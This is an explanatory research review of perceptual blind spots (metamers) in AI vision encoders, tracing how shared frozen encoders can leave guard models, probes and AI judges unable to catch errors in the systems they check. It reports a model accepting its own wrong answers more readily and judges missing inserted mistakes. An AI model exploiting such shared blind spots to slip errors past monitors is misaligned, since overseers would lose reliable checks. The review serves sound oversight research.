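# Perceptual blind spots in AI encoders and their consequences for AI-assisted oversight

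## What encoders, monitors and metamers are

An encoder is the part of an AI system that turns an image or a sound into numbers that the rest of the system uses. It gives nearly the same numbers to some images that people tell apart at a glance, and clearly different numbers to some that people cannot tell apart. Researchers look for both kinds of mismatch with a method from the study of human vision that uses metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a given observer treats as the same. These mismatches matter for AI safety because developers increasingly use one AI system to check another, and the checker may contain the same encoder as the system it checks.

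*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading image models of the time on questions about photographs, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?", and most of the models scored below chance. The photographs came in pairs that look plainly different to a person but that CLIP, a widely used encoder, turns into nearly the same numbers. Suppose a developer adds an automatic checker that receives the photograph, the question and the model's wrong answer, and either approves or rejects the answer. If the checker also uses CLIP, it gets nearly the same numbers for a left-facing dog as for a right-facing one, so it has little except the wording of the answer to judge by. If it approves, the person reading the result sees two systems agree on a wrong answer.

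The checker in this case is invented, but a similar case occurs in medical imaging. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. For one model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 4.36 times as high when the answer was its own as when it came from another model. The encoder may or may not be the cause, because a model checking its own answers shares every component with the answerer, not just the encoder.

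Models' difficulty in judging which way an object faces, at least, is well documented. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on object orientation. The best model averaged 54.2% on coarse questions, such as whether a car faces toward or away from the camera, while guessing would score about 26%. The newest models tested were GPT-5-mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may well do better.

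### From photograph to answer

A vision-language model is a language model that receives images through an encoder. Most consist of an encoder, then a connector, then a language model, as laid out in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), for example, describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity with this typical design.

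1. Software resizes the image to 384 by 384 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 442,368 numbers.
2. The encoder, a version of Google's SigLIP, divides the image into 27 rows of 27 small squares, or patches. It processes the 729 patches together, so what it computes for one patch also depends on the others.
3. The encoder puts out a list of 1,152 numbers for each patch. These lists are the patch tokens.
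4. The connector, a small network of two layers, converts each list into one of 2,048 numbers, the format in which the language model represents words.
5. The language model takes in the 729 converted lists alongside the words of the question and writes its answer.

*Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same pipeline in symbols. The encoder *f* maps an image *I* to a table of features *Z* = *f*(*I*), with one row per patch, and the connector maps *Z* into the language model's space. In this design the language model has no other access to the image. Two images with exactly the same *Z* therefore give the language model the same input, however different they look to a person.

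The number of patch tokens varies between encoders. The encoder in Google's Gemma 3 produces 4,096 tokens for an image 896 pixels wide, while InternVL3-14B's produces 256 for an image 448 pixels wide (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026). Google's audio encoder similarly cuts a recording into 40-millisecond chunks and outputs 25 lists of numbers per second (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, *EmbeddingGemma 2*, 2026).

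Some systems use a single list of numbers for the whole image, called a pooled embedding, which is often made by averaging the patch tokens. Pooled embeddings suit search because a computer can compare two of them very quickly. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

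Pooling loses information. In the example above, the patch tokens hold 839,808 numbers, almost twice as many as the image, whereas the pooled embedding holds 1,152, or one for every 384 in the image. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for a score that takes little compute and predicts how well an encoder works once a developer has built a full model around it. When the score compared images by their pooled embeddings, its rank correlation with the finished models' performance was 0.19. Comparing patch tokens instead raised this to 0.55. The patch tokens evidently carry detail that matters to the language model and that averaging removes.

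### Why developers reuse encoders and freeze them

Most developers use an existing encoder, often CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2, instead of training their own from scratch. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to place each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the same training batch. Google's SigLIP learned to decide separately for each image-caption pair whether the two belong together. Meta's DINOv2 learned from images without captions to produce consistent features for different crops of the same image and to predict the features of hidden patches.

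Lecture slides by Xia and Liu (2026), *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, describe how training has changed since CLIP. CLIP was trained to match whole images with short captions, so it received little direct training on fine local detail. SigLIP 2 keeps the matching task and adds tasks on parts of the image, such as predicting the features of masked patches and linking a description to a box in the image.

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) shows most clearly what a developer gains by reusing an encoder. The researchers trained the same small language model with and without a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder, and measured how well it predicted the digits in answers about scanned documents. Replacing a blank grey image with the real one raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two to three points without it. The benefit came from the encoder's earlier training. In a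 related run, a smaller model given the SigLIP 2 architecture with random starting weights extracted no more from images over 8 billion tokens than a model without an encoder.

Developers who reuse an existing encoder often freeze it, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the parts around it. Yang and colleagues built 210 vision-language models this way, from 70 encoders and three language models. They first trained only the connector, then the connector and the language model together. Developers freeze encoders partly to save computing resources. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, freezing halved the memory needed to store intermediate results during training. A frozen encoder also gives the same output every time for the same input, so a developer can compute the outputs once and store them, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) did with a video encoder. Freezing can also make experiments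 easier to interpret. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only a small bridge between them, so that differences in accuracy would reflect the encoder's features.

A single encoder, or a near copy, therefore ends up inside many models. Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* that most model families enlarge the language part while reusing nearly identical vision encoders. The 3-, 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL are an example. A larger model in such a family has more capacity to reason about a picture, but it receives much the same encoder output.

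Not all models use a frozen encoder. InternVL3's developers adapted its encoder through joint training. For EmbeddingGemma 2, Google's team copied the audio encoder bit for bit from two Gemma 4 models and kept it frozen, but trained the vision encoder further. Schechter Vera and colleagues found this further training critical for quality. Other models have no separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B feeds patches of pixels to the language model through a light conversion step, and Ge and colleagues found that it and other large encoder-free models learn to use the arrangement of an image, including text. Such models may still have blind spots, but they do not inherit them from a frozen encoder.

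### Monitors

A monitor is an automatic check on another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity. Monitors for systems that handle images come in three main forms.

A guard model is a separate model that labels content as safe or unsafe. Developers usually make one by retraining a general model. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down and fine-tuning Llama 4 Scout, and that GuardReasoner-VL started out as Qwen2.5-VL. A guard can therefore start with a general model's encoder.

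A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the monitored model. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, describes an elaborate version. As the main model processes each token, PGuard takes a weighted average of the activity at several layers and computes a probability for each category of risk. If any probability crosses a threshold, PGuard raises a flag. It leaves the main model's weights unchanged, and it added only 0.82% to 2.26% to the running time of a model with 122 billion parameters. It also did better than Llama Guard 4 on requests that include images, scoring 0.741 against 0.474 on F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms). But a probe reads only the main model's activity, which also lacks whatever the encoder dropped from the image.

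An AI judge is a general model instructed to grade another model's output, for example by scoring an answer about an image out of ten or by choosing the better of two answers. Developers use such judges to compare models and to supply the reward signal in training. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested how often judges miss mistakes by inserting errors into good outputs, such as moving a book from under a table to on top of it. In some settings, four leading models from early 2026 missed more than half of the errors.

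### Metamers in colour vision

The word metamer comes from the study of colour. A lamp that emits only light with a wavelength near 580 nanometres looks yellow. So does a patch of a computer screen that emits a mixture of red and green light, though it may emit very little light at 580 nanometres. The two can look identical to a person with ordinary colour vision, but an instrument that measures wavelengths can distinguish them.

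The explanation lies in the retina, which samples colour with three types of cone cell. Each type responds to a broad range of wavelengths and reports only a total. If *L*(λ) is the power of a light at wavelength λ, and *S*ₖ(λ) is the sensitivity of cone type *k*, then the response of that type is

*R*ₖ = Σ *S*ₖ(λ) *L*(λ), for *k* = 1, 2, 3,

where the sum runs over all visible wavelengths. Suppose we describe a light by its power at 31 wavelengths, from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10. The cones reduce those 31 numbers to three. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the light without changing any of the three totals, provided that the power at no wavelength falls below zero. Two lights with the same totals are metamers, and no later stage of the visual system can separate them by colour, because the difference never got past the cones.

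Researchers can use metamers to learn about the observer. Young and Helmholtz argued in the nineteenth century that colour vision depends on three channels, and colour-matching experiments supported this theory long before physiologists could record directly from cones. Metamers also differ between observers. For example, someone with only two working types of cone accepts colour matches that most people reject. An encoder, too, reduces its input to a set of responses, so researchers can study its metamers in the same way. They can also synthesise a "model metamer", an input that produces the same activity at a chosen layer as a reference image.

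### Where people and models disagree

With two observers, a person and a model, any pair of inputs falls into one of four cases.

| | The model represents the two as the same | The model represents the two as different |
|---|---|---|
| **A person sees no difference** | Agreement: one pixel is a shade brighter, and neither registers it | Over-sensitivity: a faint pattern of pixel changes alters the model's output |
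| **A person sees a difference** | Blind spot, if the difference matters: a dog facing left and a dog facing right | Agreement: a dog and a car |

An encoder is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its representation the same. Many invariances are useful, since a dog is still a dog when it moves slightly to the left in the frame. A blind spot is an invariance, or near-invariance, to a difference that matters to people. Over-sensitivity is the reverse mismatch, where the model responds to a difference that people cannot see.

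Two images rarely have exactly equal representations outside constructed examples, so researchers have to decide how close two representations must be to count as the same, and under what viewing conditions to test people. Whether two images count as the same to the model also depends on which layer is examined. Two images can produce different patch tokens with nearly the same average, in which case the pooled embedding has a blind spot that the layer before it lacks.

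Whether an encoder is blind to a property also depends on the readout, which is whatever extracts information from the representation. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, tested vision-language models that are poor at judging how far an image or object has been turned. They used linear regression to predict the sine and cosine of the rotation angle as weighted sums of the values in the patch tokens from the same models' encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. This recovered the rotation with an average error of less than three degrees. Each regression was trained on many rotations of one scene and tested on new rotations of that scene, so it is far from a readout that would work on any photograph. Still, the information was in the patch tokens, and the language models were not making good use of it. It would therefore be wrong to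 call those encoders blind to rotation without specifying the readout.

Finally, whether an omission is a blind spot depends on what the system is for. An encoder that drops the direction a dog is facing works well for searching a photo library for "dog", because the user wants every dog. But dropping direction is a blind spot in a system that has to work out whether the car ahead is driving toward it or away from it.

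## How model metamers are made and what they have shown

### A toy encoder

A simple encoder might take an image of three pixels with brightnesses (*a*, *b*, *c*) and output two numbers, (*a* + *b*, *b* + *c*). The images (5, 4, 3) and (7, 2, 5) both give (9, 7), so they are metamers for this encoder.

The second image equals the first plus (2, −2, 2). Any other multiple of (1, −1, 1) would work, because raising the two outer pixels and lowering the middle one by the same amount leaves both sums unchanged. If brightness must be a whole number no lower than zero, eight images share the output (9, 7), from (2, 7, 0) to (9, 0, 7). The encoder still responds to most changes. For example, adding 1 to the first pixel alone changes the output to (10, 7).

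A little algebra is enough to find the unseen pattern here, because the toy encoder only adds. Real encoders pass their sums through many layers of non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The algebra soon becomes unmanageable, so researchers search for metamers instead.

### How the search works

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, used such a search to test image and speech networks. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied a refined version to a wide range of networks.

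The researcher picks a reference, such as a photograph of a bear, and a layer of the network. Running the network on the reference gives a list of activations, *A*, at that layer. Running it on an image of random noise gives a different list, *A*′. The mismatch between them is

‖*A*′ − *A*‖ / ‖*A*‖,

the distance between the two lists divided by the length of the first, so that layers with large activations and layers with small ones are on the same scale. Gradient descent then works out, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would reduce the mismatch, and changes all the pixels slightly in the helpful direction. Developers train networks with the same technique, but in training the weights change, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. In the 2023 study the search ran for 24,000 steps, with a cap on the size of each step that halved every 3,000 steps.

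The toy encoder shows how a metamer can keep some of the noise it started from. Suppose the reference is (5, 4, 3), with output (9, 7), and the starting noise is (6, 1, 5), with output (7, 6). The mismatch is √5 / √130, or about 0.2. Gradient descent brings it to zero at (7, 2, 5), which is different from the reference. Moving along (1, −1, 1) has no effect on the mismatch, so the search never moves in that direction, and the noise's component along it stays the same. (The quantity *a* − *b* + *c* is 10 before and after.) Something similar happens in real networks. The search corrects the features that the network responds to, but matching the output doesn't require removing the rest of the noise, which helps to explain why so many metamers look like noise.

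In the networks that Feather and colleagues studied, each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so a close match at one layer carries through to all later layers. If the network labels the reference "bear", it should label the metamer "bear" too. Activations at earlier layers can differ, and generally do.

### Checking the match

Gradient descent only gets close to a match, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. For the first, they drew a million random pairs of images or sounds from the training data and measured how similar each pair's activations were, using two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. The metamer and its reference had to be more alike than this chance range on all three measures. For the second, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the reference. If a network had no labels, the researchers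 trained a simple classifier on top of it. Very few metamers passed the first check and failed the second.

They also left out an extra term that rewards smooth, natural-looking images. Computer scientists had been using gradient descent for years to make pictures of what networks represent, usually with such a term. It makes the pictures easier to read, but it can hide a mismatch with human vision, because part of what looks natural then comes from the term and not from the network.

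### The human test

People then try to recognise the metamers. If they cannot, the network has an invariance that people lack, since it treats the metamer and the reference as the same.

Josh McDermott, the senior researcher on both studies, told MIT News that if a good model of hearing treats two sounds as the same, a human listener should too. The experiments used a more lenient test, in which participants only had to name the object or word. People can notice differences that are irrelevant to the task, such as a change in the background behind a bear, and it would be unfair to fail a network trained only to name objects for ignoring them. A metamer that people cannot recognise would also fail the stricter same-or-different test.

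Passing this test is much less informative than failing it. A network that copied its input unchanged would pass perfectly, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself, but it would explain nothing about vision.

### What Feather and colleagues found

The 2019 study found that people could recognise metamers from early layers of image and speech networks but not those from deep layers. The 2023 study tested whether this held more generally.

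For vision, the researchers took 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear and bicycle. They made metamers from several layers of five object-recognition networks, and later of five more networks trained on larger datasets, including CLIP. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people got about 89% of ordinary photographs right, and the online participants did at least as well. Their accuracy was lower for metamers from later layers, and close to chance (one in 16) for those from the last layers. The networks labelled the same metamers as reliably as the original photographs.

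A similar hearing experiment used two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second speech clip. Both began with a fixed simulation of the inner ear, which splits sound into frequency bands. Participants heard a clip and typed the word, choosing from 793 possibilities. Their accuracy again dropped sharply for metamers made from late layers, which sounded like noise.

The five networks in the first vision experiment included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict neural responses in the visual system. A network can therefore predict brain responses to natural images well and still have invariances very unlike those of people.

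Feather and colleagues also tested several possible explanations for the decline in recognition. Poor matching did not explain it, because the matches were generally close and the small differences in how close they were did not predict which metamers people recognised. Training with category labels did not explain it either, because four networks trained without labels, mainly by giving similar embeddings to different crops of the same image, showed the same decline. Image networks also tend to rely on texture more than people do, but training on images with altered textures made no difference. Adding the smoothness term to the search made the metamers somewhat more recognisable, but still far less so than natural images.

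A more basic possibility is that brains discard less information than the networks do. An observer could recognise a dog from any angle by representing "dog" and "angle" separately, without giving all views of a dog the same representation. Feather and colleagues suggest that training a network on many tasks at once might encourage such representations; the networks in their study mostly learned a single task.

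### Idiosyncratic invariances

Feather and colleagues also tested whether other networks could recognise the metamers, giving each network's metamers to all the other networks for the same sense. Metamers from late layers of ResNet50, a standard image network, were generally as unrecognisable to the other networks as they were to people. Across 219 combinations of image network and layer, the metamers that people found hard were also hard for other networks. The researchers call the invariances behind this result idiosyncratic, meaning that they are specific to a particular network and not required by the task.

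Unlike a checker that shares the frozen encoder, one with a different encoder would probably respond differently to one of these metamers than to its reference. In the hearing experiment, sharing even one component may have mattered. Metamers from the standard speech network transferred to other networks better than those from the standard image network, and the researchers suggest this may be because all the speech networks shared the same simulated inner ear.

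One objection is that people might have idiosyncratic invariances too, in which case the experiments' results would reflect a general property of recognition systems, not a difference between people and machines. Nobody can check this directly, because making a metamer for one person's brain would require a level of access to its activity and connections that researchers have only for artificial networks. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to a network greatly reduce its idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system can do without many of them. It is still unknown how many a person has.

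### Adversarial training

The most effective of these changes was adversarial training. The developer repeatedly looks for a tiny change to each image that pushes the network towards a wrong label, then trains the network to give the changed image the right label. This is meant to correct over-sensitivity. It was not obvious that it would also reduce blindness, since a network could stop reacting to invisible changes and still ignore visible ones.

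Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people than those from standard networks in all five image networks that the researchers first tested. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. The metamers also became more recognisable to other networks, which suggests that adversarial training had removed idiosyncratic invariances. For speech, applying the adversarial changes to the output of the simulated ear worked better than applying them to the raw sound. But even with adversarial training, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images and sounds.

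It is not clear why adversarial training helps. It makes networks more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes, and this robustness may make their invariances more human, but the evidence is mixed. Across 26 image networks, robustness correlated with the recognisability of metamers at 0.73, but most of that correlation came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

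Two variants of AlexNet, an older image network, show the same thing more directly. One blurred its internal maps before shrinking them, so that fine patterns would not turn into false coarse ones. The other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and added some random noise. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised metamers from the first far more often, mainly at intermediate layers. Feather told MIT's McGovern Institute, "we don't really know why it has that effect".

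### Metamers that match several networks at once

The AlexNet and ResNet networks in these experiments are now old, and later researchers have adapted the method in different ways. *MAME* (2025), for example, uses feedback from human observers to guide the search.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) followed up the finding about idiosyncratic invariances. If each network has its own invariances, an image that matches the reference in several networks at once cannot depend on those of just one. It should therefore keep more of what the networks have in common and be easier to recognise.

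Their search spends ten steps reducing the mismatch for one network, then ten on the next, rotating through the set for 40,000 steps in total. They tried it on six sets of networks at three depths: 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network. Some sets were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and others were vision transformers, which can combine information from distant patches at any layer. "Robust" networks had been trained on perturbed images, in most cases adversarial ones. All the sets gave recognisable metamers at 20% depth, but at 80% the results differed between sets.

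| Networks matched | Metamers at 80% depth |
|---|---|
| One convolutional network | Unrecognisable |
| One transformer | Unrecognisable |
| Four convolutional networks | Recognisable, with visible noise |
| Three robust convolutional networks | Recognisable and clear, with a checkerboard pattern |
| Four transformers | Neither natural-looking nor recognisable |
| Four robust transformers | Natural-looking, but other networks recognise them poorly |

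The convolutional results fit the prediction well. Other networks recognised about 42% of the late-layer metamers on average, whereas in previous experiments they had usually recognised fewer than 20%. In a further test at the middle depth, the researchers drew 100 random sets of two to ten networks from a collection of 31, mixing robust and ordinary ones. Other networks recognised about 75% of the resulting metamers.

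An image can closely match the reference in four transformers and still be unrecognisable to other networks. Those four transformers appear to share some invariances that the other networks lack, and combining them would not remove these. This matters because most encoders in current vision-language models are transformers. However, the transformers in this study were image classifiers, and encoders trained on captions might behave differently.

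Lukas and colleagues measured recognition by scoring the metamers with other networks, relying on the earlier finding that networks and people tend to fail on the same ones. But their results suggest that networks are an imperfect substitute for people. At the shallowest depth, where the metamers looked recognisable, other networks recognised only about 48% of them, fewer than at the middle depth. The researchers note that small changes can cause a network to fail even when the image is still clear to a person. A low score can therefore reflect over-sensitivity in the scoring networks. The study also stopped at 80% depth, while Feather and colleagues found the worst results at the last layers, so it has not shown that people would recognise ensemble metamers from the end of a network.

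### Graphs and predicted brain responses

The method also works on networks that process graphs, which are sets of items joined by links, such as papers that cite one another. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for graphs that had different links or item features but produced the same internal activity. They found what they describe as extreme invariance in several standard designs. Changes to the networks' design and training only partly reduced this invariance.

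People cannot recognise a table of hundreds of item features by eye, as they can a bear, so Xu and colleagues used a numerical measure of how similar two graphs were. They counted it against a network if it gave the same labels to graphs with low similarity scores. The results show that the networks ignore many differences between graphs, but this is a fault only if the measure captures the differences that matter.

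*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of what different networks share. In this field, an encoding model predicts a person's brain activity from the image they are looking at. Ono and colleagues built 1,280 of these models from 80 image networks, for eight people and two areas of the visual cortex. They grouped the networks into 15 families according to their design. They then made 9,000 metamers, each of which kept the predicted brain responses nearly the same for every model in one family, and tested whether the other families' predictions also stayed the same.

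They measured the change on a scale where 0 means no change in the predicted response and 1 means a change as large as the average difference between two separate photographs. The average was 0.087 for the family a metamer was made for and 0.413 for other families. The low figure within a family was expected, since the search had matched those networks. The figure for other families is well above 0, so the families differ in what they ignore, but well below 1, so a metamer made for one family partly works for the others.

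The two halves of the target image set gave almost the same ranking of which families' metamers worked on which others (a reliability of 0.977). Transfer could be stronger in one direction than in the other, and most of this asymmetry came from each family's general tendencies rather than from specific pairings.

By this measure, idiosyncrasy seems to be a matter of degree. However, Ono and colleagues did not ask people to recognise the metamers, and they compared predicted brain responses rather than the networks' embeddings. They had also fitted all the models to the same kind of brain data, which may make the networks look more alike than they are.

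### What noise-like metamers leave open

Most late-layer metamers look like noise that no camera would produce. They prove that the network ignores some information in an image, but they do not show how often this affects its processing of real images.

Suppose the toy encoder's world contained only smooth images, in which the middle pixel is always the average of its two neighbours. The image (5, 4, 3) is smooth, but (7, 2, 5) is not. In that world the encoder would never confuse two images. The sum of its two outputs is four times the middle pixel, and their difference is the difference between the outer pixels, so the outputs determine all three pixels. The encoder would still have metamers, and a search that started from noise would still find them. But if the world also contained striped images, (7, 2, 5) might be one of them, and the encoder would then confuse it with (5, 4, 3).

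Feather and colleagues acknowledge that networks like theirs often behave much as people do on natural images and sounds. Training determines a network's behaviour on inputs like the training data, but many different networks can fit that data equally well and still differ on other inputs, such as noise metamers. To find out how often an encoder fails in practice, researchers have to look for confusions among real photographs.

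The search also does not sample a network's metamers evenly. It finds those that are easy to reach from noise, which may be more representative of all the metamers for some networks than for others. One good example is enough to show that a network has an invariance people lack, so that finding still holds. But when one network's metamers are somewhat more recognisable than another's, part of the difference could come from the search.

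The recognition test can also miss blind spots. With only 16 options, participants can beat chance on badly distorted images. More importantly, they only have to name the category, so a metamer of a left-facing dog that looked to everyone like a right-facing dog would pass.

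## Why an encoder must treat some different images alike

The toy encoder has metamers because it turns three numbers into two. An encoder that produces a pooled embedding reduces its input far more. There are fewer possible embeddings than possible images, so it must give some different images exactly the same embedding.

### Counting images and embeddings

The CLIP model ViT-L/14 turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into an embedding of 768 numbers, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP. With three colour values per pixel, each image consists of 150,528 numbers, or 1,204,224 bits at the usual 8 bits per colour value. The embedding takes up 24,576 bits at 32 bits per number.

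There are 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible images, but at most 2 to the power of 24,576 possible embeddings. On average, at least 2 to the power of 1,179,648 images must share each embedding. Better training cannot prevent this, because the argument depends only on the sizes of the input and output.

The argument fails for patch tokens. A higher-resolution version of the same encoder takes in images of 336 by 336 pixels, or 338,688 numbers (about 2.7 million bits). It divides each image into 576 patches and computes 1,024 numbers for each patch, or 589,824 numbers in total (about 18.9 million bits). The output has more than enough bits to give every image its own set of patch tokens, so any blind spot in those tokens must have another cause.

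Encoders use only part of this room for visual detail. In *UniSpace*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to rebuild images from the activity at different depths of SigLIP 2. The typical error was about 1% of the full brightness range from the first layer (a signal-to-noise ratio of 39.29 decibels) and about 9% from the last (20.96 decibels). The researchers then replaced the first step, which converts each patch of pixels into a list of numbers, with a random conversion and left the later layers unchanged. The error at the last layer fell to about 6%. The later layers can therefore carry more detail than they normally do, but training had made them and the first step work together to simplify the image.

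How much detail survives to the encoder's last layer is less clear. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt images from the final patch tokens of frozen encoders. With both DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, they got better scores than a standard compression network used in image generators. However, their score compares the overall statistics of the rebuilt and original images, so a decoder can do well by filling in plausible details that the originals lacked. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) greatly improved such reconstructions by adding the outputs of earlier layers to the last layer's output, which suggests that some detail is lost between those layers and the last.

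How many numbers a model produces for an image is a poor guide to what they contain. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover five-character codes in pictures of documents from several models' visual tokens. InternVL, which has an encoder, produces 1,048,576 numbers per image, and Gemma 4, which has none, produces slightly fewer. The researchers recovered 42 of 48 codes from Gemma 4's tokens but could only locate the codes on the page from InternVL's. They trained their decoders on only 192 pages, so a better decoder might still read the codes from InternVL's tokens.

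Resizing can also make two different images identical before they reach the encoder. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that resizing removes completely. With one common method of halving an image's width, adding (1, −3, 3, −1), or any multiple of it, to four neighbouring pixels has no effect on the result. The researchers used such patterns to add a third mark to a picture containing two. This changed the correct count, but the two versions were identical bit for bit after resizing. No model that receives only the resized image can do better than chance on such a pair. The method worked on the image processing of several models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

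These collisions are probably rare in practice. The construction worked in 17 of 20 resizing setups, and all 17 shrank the image by a whole-number factor, which seldom happens with natural images. After the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to suit the method, they got only 48 working pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in eight of them.

### Why counting is not enough

Counting proves that collisions exist, but not that any of them involve a goose and a dog. Almost all of the possible images in the count look like the static on an untuned television. An embedding of 24,576 bits could give each of a trillion trillion photographs (about 2 to the power of 80) its own value and use almost none of the available values. All the collisions could then be between images of static, where they would not matter. Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests,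 because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

Near collisions matter as well as exact ones. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that standard text-only language models almost surely give different prompts different internal representations. But the proof assumes no rounding, and two representations can differ by too little to be useful. For images, Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that if two images reach a model as different numbers, however slight the difference, some possible checker can tell them apart. But a real checker has learned from limited data and may well miss the difference.

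### Same confidence, same scores, same embedding

Researchers have mostly studied whether meaningful images collide by testing classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes. ResNet50, for example, computes an embedding of 2,048 numbers, turns it into 1,000 class scores, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each probability is the classifier's confidence in that class. A classifier can treat two images as the same in a weak or a strong sense.

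The weakest condition for treating two images alike is equal confidence in one class. If both images get 0.6 for "goose", the remaining 0.4 might go mostly to "swan" for one image and to "terrier" for the other.

Requiring equal scores for all 1,000 classes is stricter, but the embeddings can still differ. Each score is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers, so the embedding can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score.

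Equal embeddings are the strictest condition because they guarantee equal scores, equal confidence in every class, and equal results from anything else a developer computes from the embedding alone.

### Changing the picture but not the scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) produced very different images with exactly equal scores for all 1,000 classes. They used an invertible network, which outputs as many numbers as it takes in and can run backwards to recover the image. The first 1,000 outputs are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The network's error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 29.5%, close to ResNet18's 30.4%, so the unusual design did not make it a bad classifier.

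The researchers ran the network on two photographs. They combined the 1,000 scores from the first with all the remaining outputs from the second, then ran the network backwards on the combination. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but got exactly the same scores as the first. They could pair almost any content with any set of scores this way. They also got an approximate version to work on ResNet152, an ordinary network, with gradient descent.

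A simpler experiment suggests that a shortage of training data is not the cause. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in 100-dimensional space lay on an inner sphere or on an outer one ten times as wide. The network got every case right, but the researchers could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

One explanation is that the standard training objective, cross-entropy, rewards a classifier for giving the right label but not for using all the evidence. If feathers are enough to identify every goose in the training photographs, also checking for a beak does little to reduce the training loss. An image with goose feathers and no beak may then get the same scores as an image of a goose.

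The invertible network's full output is different for every image, so no information is lost there. The collision happens only because the classifier uses 1,000 of the outputs and not the rest. The experiment therefore shows that images can get equal scores even when their embeddings differ.

### From a goose to a dog

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a method for ordinary networks that keeps the confidence in one class high while the image changes. It relies on the idea of a level set. If *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the network's confidence that image *x* belongs to class *j*, then the level set for confidence *p* is

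{*x* : *f*ⱼ(*x*) = *p*},

the set of all images that get exactly that confidence. The superlevel set contains all images that get *p* or more.

A contour line on a map is a level set of height, meaning that every point on it is at the same height. The steepest way up is at right angles to the line. The line has one dimension, one fewer than the map. A 224 by 224 pixel RGB image has 150,528 dimensions, so a level set of the model's confidence normally has 150,527. The gradient at any point gives the direction in which confidence rises fastest, and a small step in any direction at right angles to it leaves confidence almost unchanged.

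The search starts from one photograph, such as a goose, and heads for another, such as a Scottish terrier.

1. Subtract the current image from the target photograph to get the direction of travel.
2. Remove the part of that direction that lies along the gradient.
3. Take a step in the direction that remains, and add a tiny correction to restore any lost confidence.
4. Repeat, and stop if the confidence falls too far below its starting value.

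A standard ResNet50 kept classifying an image as "goose" with very high confidence as the search changed it into one that any person would call a dog. The researchers repeated the search with about 1,000 starting photographs and five targets for each. The final images differed from the target photographs by about two brightness levels out of 255 on average, which is very hard to see.

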